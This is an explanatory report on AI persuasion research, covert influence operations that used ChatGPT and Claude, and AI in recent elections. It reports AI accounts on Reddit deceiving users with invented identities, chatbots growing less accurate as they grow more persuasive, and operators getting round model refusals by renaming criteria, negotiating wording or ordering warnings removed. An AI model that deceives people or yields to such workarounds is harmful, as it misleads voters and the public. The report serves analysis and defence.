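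When Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts, the persuasive effect fell by more than half, PsyPost reports. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. The evidence that the number of claims affects persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular instruction does.

The chatbots' claims are often wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. The share fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of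 its claims would be inaccurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

The experiments don't support the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's own account of the work, offers a simpler explanation for inaccuracy in persuasive messages: a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

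In the contest with debaters, inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was untrue (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A propagandist with a weak case can therefore invent claims to support it and expect few people to notice during the conversation.

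### From opinions to actions

An influence operation may want people to march, donate or share something, and changing their opinions doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would act, using 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could open the petition and sign it with their name and email address, and only completed signatures counted.

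People who talked with the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group in September 2025, and 19.7 points more likely in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but it also changed some of the petitions and the persuasion strategies, so the rise doesn't measure progress in the models.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first experiment and eight strategies in their second. The correlations between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it were only 0.05 and 0.18. With so few conditions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but two other results support the finding. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies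 for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Also, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

A campaign can change few minds and still get its sympathisers to act. The experiments with expert persuaders included a similar test, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised the amount by 21 pence on average compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity raised it by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

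Giving a signature or a pound is a small commitment. No comparable experiment has shown that a chatbot can get people to vote differently weeks later or take a serious personal risk.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich, who asked to remain anonymous, tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 3% of ordinary users' comments won a delta. AI comments based on the post alone won one 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the AI also had another model's guesses about the author's age, gender and politics, based on earlier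 posts, which again suggests that personalisation adds little. Comments from a model fine-tuned on past delta-winning replies did worse than the other AI comments, at 9%.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The team left out 583 posts that had disappeared by the end, more than half the total. Ordinary users write whatever they like, often quickly, while the AI system wrote 16 drafts for every post and published the winner of a knockout contest. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Users may have awarded deltas more for the invented experience than for the argument. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI can deceive people, because the team saw no user voice a suspicion that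 an AI had written the comments.

None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and its rules forbade AI comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. However, that method can't show whether a real reader changes their mind.

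The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish, so other researchers can judge only the short summary.

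### Arguing people out of false beliefs

The same method can correct falsehoods. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. In a later study that Waldron describes, the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect seems to come from the arguments themselves rather than from deference to a machine that people take to be neutral.

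Chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as they did in a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. The same method can correct people or deceive them, depending on the chatbot's instructions.

Persuasion still depends partly on trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. A reputation for bias could therefore protect people from a partisan chatbot, but it would also make an accurate one less persuasive.

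### Does it matter that participants were paid?

Researchers paid almost everyone in these experiments to pay attention, which a propagandist can't do, and this is a serious objection to using the results as a forecast. Suppose an operation contacts 100,000 people and one in a hundred holds a full conversation with its chatbot. An effect of 12.9 points on those thousand people averages 0.13 points across everyone contacted, and about 0.02 points some months later. The share of people who would stay to talk is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues think winning their attention may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right argument.

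The objection weakens the comparisons within each experiment much less, because participants were paid the same whether they faced the debaters or the AI, and whether their chatbot was accurate or inaccurate. It also doesn't show that the changes of opinion were fake. Someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to give a campaign group their real email address, or to keep part of the new opinion for ten months.

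Payment also affects who takes part. People who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online are missing from the surveys, and they may be harder to persuade. The Reddit users were not paid, but they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so they don't represent the average person any better.

The objection is weakest for the chatbots that people already choose to use. Hundreds of millions of people talk with one each week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. The companies that build the models control those conversations, not outside propagandists, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

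## What have influence operations done with generative models?

Operators have used generative models for most of the desk work in an influence operation, from writing comments and news stories to drafting staff contracts and reports to superiors. Most operations that investigators have exposed reached few people beyond their own accounts. The one that spread furthest, a Russian operation in Latin America, relied largely on local people who didn't know whom they were working for, and its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports.

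Nearly all the detail about these operations comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which look for misuse among their own users, ban the accounts and publish selected cases. The largest recent collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. OpenAI described five more between June and October 2026.

### The Breakout Scale

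Both companies rate operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. By 2024 Nimmo was investigating influence operations for OpenAI. The scale measures how far content has spread because outsiders can observe that, whereas they rarely know what an operator wanted and can't tell whether readers changed their minds.

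| Category | How far the content has spread | Operations from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Pro-government tweets in Kenya; Chinese campaigns on US data centres and tariffs |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A French advertising firm's fake news sites; a Malaysian election platform; the comments of "Bogus Bylines" |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | A fake-news script in Bangladesh; the International Burke Institute |
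| Four | Mainstream media have amplified it | A radio operation in the Central African Republic; the articles of "Bogus Bylines" |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people have amplified it | "Dark Clark" |
| Six | It has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | None |

An invented story about a poisoned reservoir would start in Category One while one group of users shared it on X. It would move to Category Two if the same group also shared it on Telegram, and to Category Three once unrelated groups shared it on both platforms. A newspaper report would move it to Category Four, and a senator's comment to Category Five. If the town then shut off its water, it would reach Category Six.

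A rating depends on the furthest point the content reached, not on how many people read it or what they believed afterwards. One politician's remark can therefore put an operation in Category Five even if hardly anyone heard the remark.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also fits badly when an operator doesn't need a large audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator whom the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, as if they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Such testimony needs to reach only the diplomats in the room to matter. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three because it also ran about 300 fake social media accounts. The company could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

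### Influence for hire

*Influence-as-a-service* means influence operations that private firms run for paying clients. The client needs no staff of its own and can deny involvement if someone exposes the operation. Several of the 2026 cases involve such a firm.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The network used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different countries. CopyCop rewrites news similarly but always in Russia's interest, while the French network kept changing sides, as a firm with several clients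 might.

Anthropic could not identify any of those clients. Its best clue was that the sites generally sided with the Democratic Republic of Congo's government in its conflict with Rwanda. On one day in September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other. But only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. Much of the rest may have been meant to make the sites look like real newsrooms and rank higher in search engines. Few real people engaged with any of it, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

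The Malaysian platform was more ambitious. According to Anthropic, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to it. Its developers used Claude to write software that combined census figures with millions of voter records and looked for tensions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which passed off Russian and Chinese state media as Malaysian reporting.

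The platform's dashboard showed that the fake accounts had generated millions of engagements on one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify this figure, and the firm had an incentive to inflate it because it sells engagement. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread among real users, so this operation is also in Category Two. Both firms could produce political content in bulk, but neither appears to have found an audience for it.

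Governments also use contractors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of them probably run by a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. In that campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images claiming that AI data centres push up household electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to real news stories about power prices. Many Americans already had the same worry, so the operators mainly deceived readers about who was posting.

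The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. Its operators used terms typical of China's public security system, and one of them called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese name for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI connected them to a network on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

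Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. OpenAI has a stake in this case because it was one of the targets and needs data centres to run its models, so it benefits from a finding that China is stirring up opposition to them. However, its own rating gives no reason to think that China is responsible for much of that opposition.

### A script in Bangladesh and a radio station in Bangui

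One person in northern Bangladesh ran an operation that needed very little supervision. A program sent requests to Claude in fixed batches, each for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would take about 100 batches. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube well in advance.

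The stories supported the Awami League, the party an uprising drove from power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wanted the stories to be simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

Anthropic put this operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It found no evidence, however, that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires content to reach several communities as well as several platforms, so Category Two might fit better. Choosing between neighbouring categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a difference of one category is not very meaningful.

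The operation in the Central African Republic had an audience from the start because it wrote for an existing radio station. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts on FM in Bangui, the capital. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded it in 2017. A Russian-speaking media coordinator used Claude to write daily material for the station that favoured Russia and attacked France, and told the model to avoid anything that would make the text seem AI-generated. Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried the content.

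This was the only one of the nine operations that Anthropic placed in Category Four. On Nimmo's scale, that category is for content that spreads from social media into the mainstream, but this content started on the radio, with an audience Wagner had paid to build years before Anthropic released Claude.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement at Russian state media. Four people used Claude to turn news agency copy, Telegram posts and official statements into articles and broadcast captions for outlets including RT and Sputnik. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, one of them told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The results ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that RT put on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude, and it did not rate the operation.

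### Fake institutes and invented journalists

Three operations that OpenAI exposed in the second half of 2026 tried to gain credibility by imitating research and journalism. The first to come to light was the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. Its website had an index of national sovereignty that was favourable to Russia and critical of Western countries.

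OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles investigators checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, credited one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. None of the website's articles came from ChatGPT, which the operators used to write social media posts promoting the site and to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

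Those posts typically got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The operators could have written a few dozen short posts themselves. Using ChatGPT for the promotion was a mistake, because OpenAI's investigators traced the posts back to the institute.

#### Dark Clark

OpenAI described the other two cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. It named the Russian operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The centre hired real researchers there, who worked in good faith and apparently did not know that Russians employed them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian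 influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 of the centre's articles, many of them original research.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), Johnson writes that these reports discussed wages and hiring and firing decisions, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians controlled the centre. Less often, the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they circulated a recording in which an employee of the state water company supposedly said that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny.

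Dark Clark's Category Five rating came from a hoax about Peruvian schools. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The operators, by their own account, posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
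2. A Peruvian news outlet reported that such an event had taken place at a school.
3. A Polish outlet wrote about the event.
4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on the entry of people who profess support for Bandera.

ChatGPT may have helped with the Spanish, but a competent translator could have done the same. The hoax worked because schools trusted an official-looking email and because Bandera is a sensitive subject in Poland. As with the think tank, people who did not know that Russians were involved did most of the work.

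The operators' reports are also unreliable evidence of what they achieved. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. OpenAI could independently confirm the press coverage and the politician's response, so the Category Five rating is better supported than the operators' other claims of success.

#### Bogus Bylines

The people behind the Iranian operation invented seven journalists and offered their articles about the US–Iran conflict to editors around the world. They used ChatGPT to polish the English and write the pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. It thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

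The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. Bot Mutiny reports in *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The operators and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how they distributed the content. OpenAI saw a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed since 2024. Those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

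That pattern is partly due to how the scale is defined. Category Four means that mainstream media have amplified the content, so an article in a real outlet qualifies almost by definition, however few people read it. One of the outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook, but Johnson notes that the articles often got few comments or reactions. Another was the American site Daily Kos, where one of the invented journalists posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication.

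Still, the Iranian operation may be the case in which a generative model made the most difference. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model was more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It gave them English that real outlets would publish, which he thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce a few years earlier. He described the Russians who used ChatGPT as office workers looking for a way to do less work.

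### From writing posts to running the office

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that they used OpenAI's models mainly for posts and comments, and that none rose above Category Two. All five mixed AI-generated content with material from other sources. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main difficulty.

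A year later, operators were also using ChatGPT for office work. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that the people behind an operation OpenAI called "Sneer Review" had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation.

By 2026 some operators were using models for much of their planning and management. Three accounts that Anthropic tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to write doctrine manuals and a nine-part plan for influence abroad in the official format of a government organisation. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an AI agent and stored their lists of banned words and approved sources in its long-term memory, so it could keep producing content without someone directing every session.

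The coordinator in Bangui also used Claude to manage staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

This kind of help could cut campaign costs other than that of writing. Anthropic thought that the Iranian plans would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. But an operation can produce impressive plans and still have no audience. Nobody has measured how much money these operators saved or whether the help made their campaigns more effective.

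Some operations still use models in the older way, to produce short posts and images. In Kenya, one operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets praising a minister or mocking the opposition, and used the same template to advertise shops. The Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs also consisted mostly of short comments and images. The company reports probably make the change look larger than it was, since Anthropic says it picks its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

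The models refused some requests. An operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, Claude recognised one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. These refusals probably prevented some of the worst content, but they did not end any of the operations, which the companies stopped by banning the accounts.

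### What the company reports miss

Anthropic can see an operation while people are still building it, but once the content is published, it has to rely on public sources and other companies. In Bangladesh, it never identified all the channels that carried the fake news videos, so some of the videos may have reached an audience that nobody counted. A low rating can also mean that the company intervened early. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before the network could build a real audience, so the rating doesn't show what the network would have achieved with more time.

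Each company also sees only what people do with its own models, while operators often use several. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and made its videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the people behind one of OpenAI's own earlier cases. The two companies do share some information, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the operation in Kenya.

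The best outside check on these reports concerns the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence networks, obtained two invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each costing a little over €20 a month. Its report, *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), traces them to the local coordinator of Politology, which was Wagner's influence arm and is now controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. When All Eyes on Wagner asked OpenAI about the subscriptions, the company linked them to a group of accounts, which it suspended. The users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews and done research in public sources.

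Anthropic found the radio operation, the highest-rated of its nine cases, only after a tip from the same group. All Eyes on Wagner offers a plausible reason: summarising the news or translating an article looks harmless on its own and would not set off a company's safeguards. The group had to rely on OpenAI to find out what the accounts had been doing, which limits its value as a check on the companies. But the invoices and leaked documents from inside Politology support the companies' view of who was behind the accounts.

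Users of open-weight models don't appear in these reports. OpenAI found that a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI could not explain why the two campaigns it exposed in June had used ChatGPT instead. Operators who keep everything on their own machines can still expose themselves, as CopyCop did by publishing its instructions, but more careful operators would leave investigators with only the finished posts to examine.

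## Why do most operations reach few people, and have any swayed an election?

Most influence operations reach few people because a new account or website has no audience, and filling it with AI-generated content doesn't attract one. No study has shown that AI-generated content changed the result of an election. It could still have happened, because an effect large enough to decide a close race can be too small for researchers to detect.

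### Plenty of falsehood, few readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative models and misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows that) were overblown. They reasoned that extra supply increases consumption only if falsehoods are scarce or if people want more of them than they can find. Neither seems to be true. Making up a story was easy long before ChatGPT, and many false posts already go unnoticed. The average internet user reads very little misinformation even though it is free and easy to find, while a small group of very active users reads most of it. Those users differ from other people mainly in what they want to read, because they tend to trust institutions less or to be stronger partisans. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country, but they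 are more popular in more corrupt ones.

The other limit is people's attention. A falsehood has no effect until someone sees it, and using a model to write a thousand more posts doesn't give anyone more time to read them.

Simon and colleagues also doubted that better-made falsehoods would matter much. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved versions, and the same models can help honest journalists. They calculated that, because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. But this calculation covers everything people read, and a forged recording released the night before a vote could do harm without changing the overall balance.

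A model can personalise the wording of a message, but it does not improve the advertising systems that deliver it. Simon and colleagues therefore thought the cost of reaching people would remain the bottleneck.

The operations exposed since then mostly fit this account. The Malaysian platform had about 1,000 fake accounts and no sign of real readers, while the Russian and Iranian operations that spread furthest in 2026 did so through schools, editors and politicians who already had an audience. Scepticism about persuasion now has less support, because chatbots have proved more persuasive than expert human persuaders. But researchers paid the participants, which removed the obstacle that Simon and colleagues considered most important. The petition experiments also suggest that a small, willing audience can matter if the operators want action more than agreement.

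Simon and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media and could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. A falsehood competes with fewer other reports in a country with few independent news outlets.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The 2026 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* extends the point about attention to all online persuasion. A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An operator therefore usually gains more by reaching more people than by making the message more persuasive.

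Suppose an operation reaches a million people and draws one in a thousand of them into a conversation with its chatbot. If the conversations raise support for the operator's view by 10 percentage points, about 100 people change their minds:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 100

| Version of the campaign | People who get the full message | Effect | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 10 points | 100 |
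| The chatbot is half as persuasive again | 1,000 | 15 points | 150 |
| One person in a hundred agrees to talk | 10,000 | 10 points | 1,000 |
| No chatbot, but all million people watch a short video | 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the video has a hundredth of the chatbot's effect on each person but changes ten times as many minds. The result depends heavily on how many people agree to talk to the chatbot, which nobody knows.

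A hundred changed minds would rarely decide an election. The voters would have to live in the right place, keep their new opinion until polling day and then vote on it. But it isn't impossible. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

The multiplication suits elections because every vote counts the same. It works poorly for operations with a narrow target, such as the invented witness testimony meant for diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council.

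### The elections of 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), commentators called the 2024 US presidential election the "first AI election". Experts warned that voters could face a flood of deepfakes. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using cases from around the world that the magazine *Wired* had collected.

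Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases. A candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost to produce without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, and concluded that the cost would have been modest. They think political misinformation depends much more on people's demand for it than on the tools used to make it.

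Their review is good evidence about the fakes that journalists noticed. It can't show how many others circulated unnoticed in private messages, and it doesn't cover machine-written text, which is much harder to recognise than a fake video of a president.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also found fewer cases than the warnings had suggested. They confirmed 16 viral pieces of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that this content had measurably changed a result in these elections or in the United States, but said there was too little data to be sure. They did think AI-generated content had inflamed political debate in the United States and helped other falsehoods spread.

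### Romania's annulled vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the one most likely to have been swayed by an online campaign. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the scheduled run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

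The court objected to the campaign's undeclared funding and to its hidden use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". Most of the published evidence was not about generative models, although this wording makes them sound central.

- *Paid promotion.* According to intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified, one TikTok user had paid influencers about $381,000 in a month to promote Georgescu. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced the money for another influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.
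- *Coordinated accounts.* The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Software can run such accounts without a generative model.
- *Platform ranking.* TikTok's recommendation system showed Georgescu's videos to a very large audience. Romanian officials complained that the platform had not treated them as election material, so they escaped restrictions that applied to his rivals. A recommendation system is a kind of AI, but it chooses which videos people see and does not make them.

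All three are ways of getting attention, and most operations fail because they don't get it. Georgescu's campaign got it by paying people who had an audience and by doing well on a platform where an unknown speaker can reach many people. A generative model might have written some of the comments, but nobody has shown that the campaign needed one.

The court also did not establish how many votes the campaign had won for Georgescu. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties, and some of his voters would presumably have chosen him or another outsider anyway.

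### The US midterms of November 2026

American campaigns used generative models openly and on a large scale in the 2026 midterm elections. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, put spending on AI-generated ads at $137 million by mid-October. The figure for the 2024 elections was $50,000. The 2026 total covers 220 ads, and *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that some were made only partly with AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the project as calling the 2026 total "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect.

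In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, published after the vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher spending total, more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

The increase is large partly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. Spending on all political advertising for the 2026 elections had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so ads known to involve AI made up less than 3% of it.

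The $137 million was the cost of showing the ads to voters, or about $620,000 per ad, while generating a short video costs very little. Campaigns could afford the exposure that covert operators usually lack.

Some of the ads were plainly misleading. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one analysis didn't disclose that they used AI. But the spending total doesn't measure disinformation, because an AI-generated ad isn't necessarily false. An openly partisan ad also isn't an influence operation.

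The Express Tribune (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, wrote that strategists and experts thought the ads appeared effective. As support, it cites a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfake videos and the videos affected their opinions. The study makes an effect on voters plausible but doesn't show that the ads won any votes. In October, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the ads' electoral impact was yet to be seen, and the spending totals published since the vote can't show whether they had any.

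Covert foreign operations, including the Chinese and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed in the months before the vote, attracted much less attention than the ads.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested whether six chatbots would help someone mislead voters. It ran the tests between February and August 2026 and followed up in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, writes that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about the election, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves. The tests do not show whether many voters would see such fakes.

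Chatbots have one advantage over fake accounts because people come to them with questions. So far, few Americans seem to ask them about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than judgements, such as whom to vote for. In an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish than in English.

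People also get election information from AI without asking for it. Xinhua reports that about 40% of voters in a survey by a political consultants' foundation had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. This audience is much larger than most covert operations have had, and the search company controls what the audience reads.

### Why an effect on a result is hard to measure

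It is hard to tell whether a fake video changed votes, because an election has no randomly assigned control group. The video mostly reaches people who already like that kind of material, and they would have voted differently from everyone else even if they had never seen it. The ballot is secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say about their vote. News events and thousands of other advertisements influence voters at the same time.

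Even a perfect experiment would need a very large sample. Suppose a fake recording lowers a candidate's support from 50% to 49.5%, enough to lose a very close race. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, six times the effect.

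Platforms have records of who saw which posts, which could make the problem easier. But Olejnik and colleagues point out that platforms restrict outsiders' access to their data. The traces of a campaign are also usually spread across several platforms.

The lack of evidence for an effect is therefore more reassuring about large effects than about small ones. Polls would probably reveal a sudden ten-point swing, but a half-point swing would leave no visible sign. Georgescu's rise was obvious as soon as officials had counted the votes, though its causes are still in dispute.

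### AI swarms

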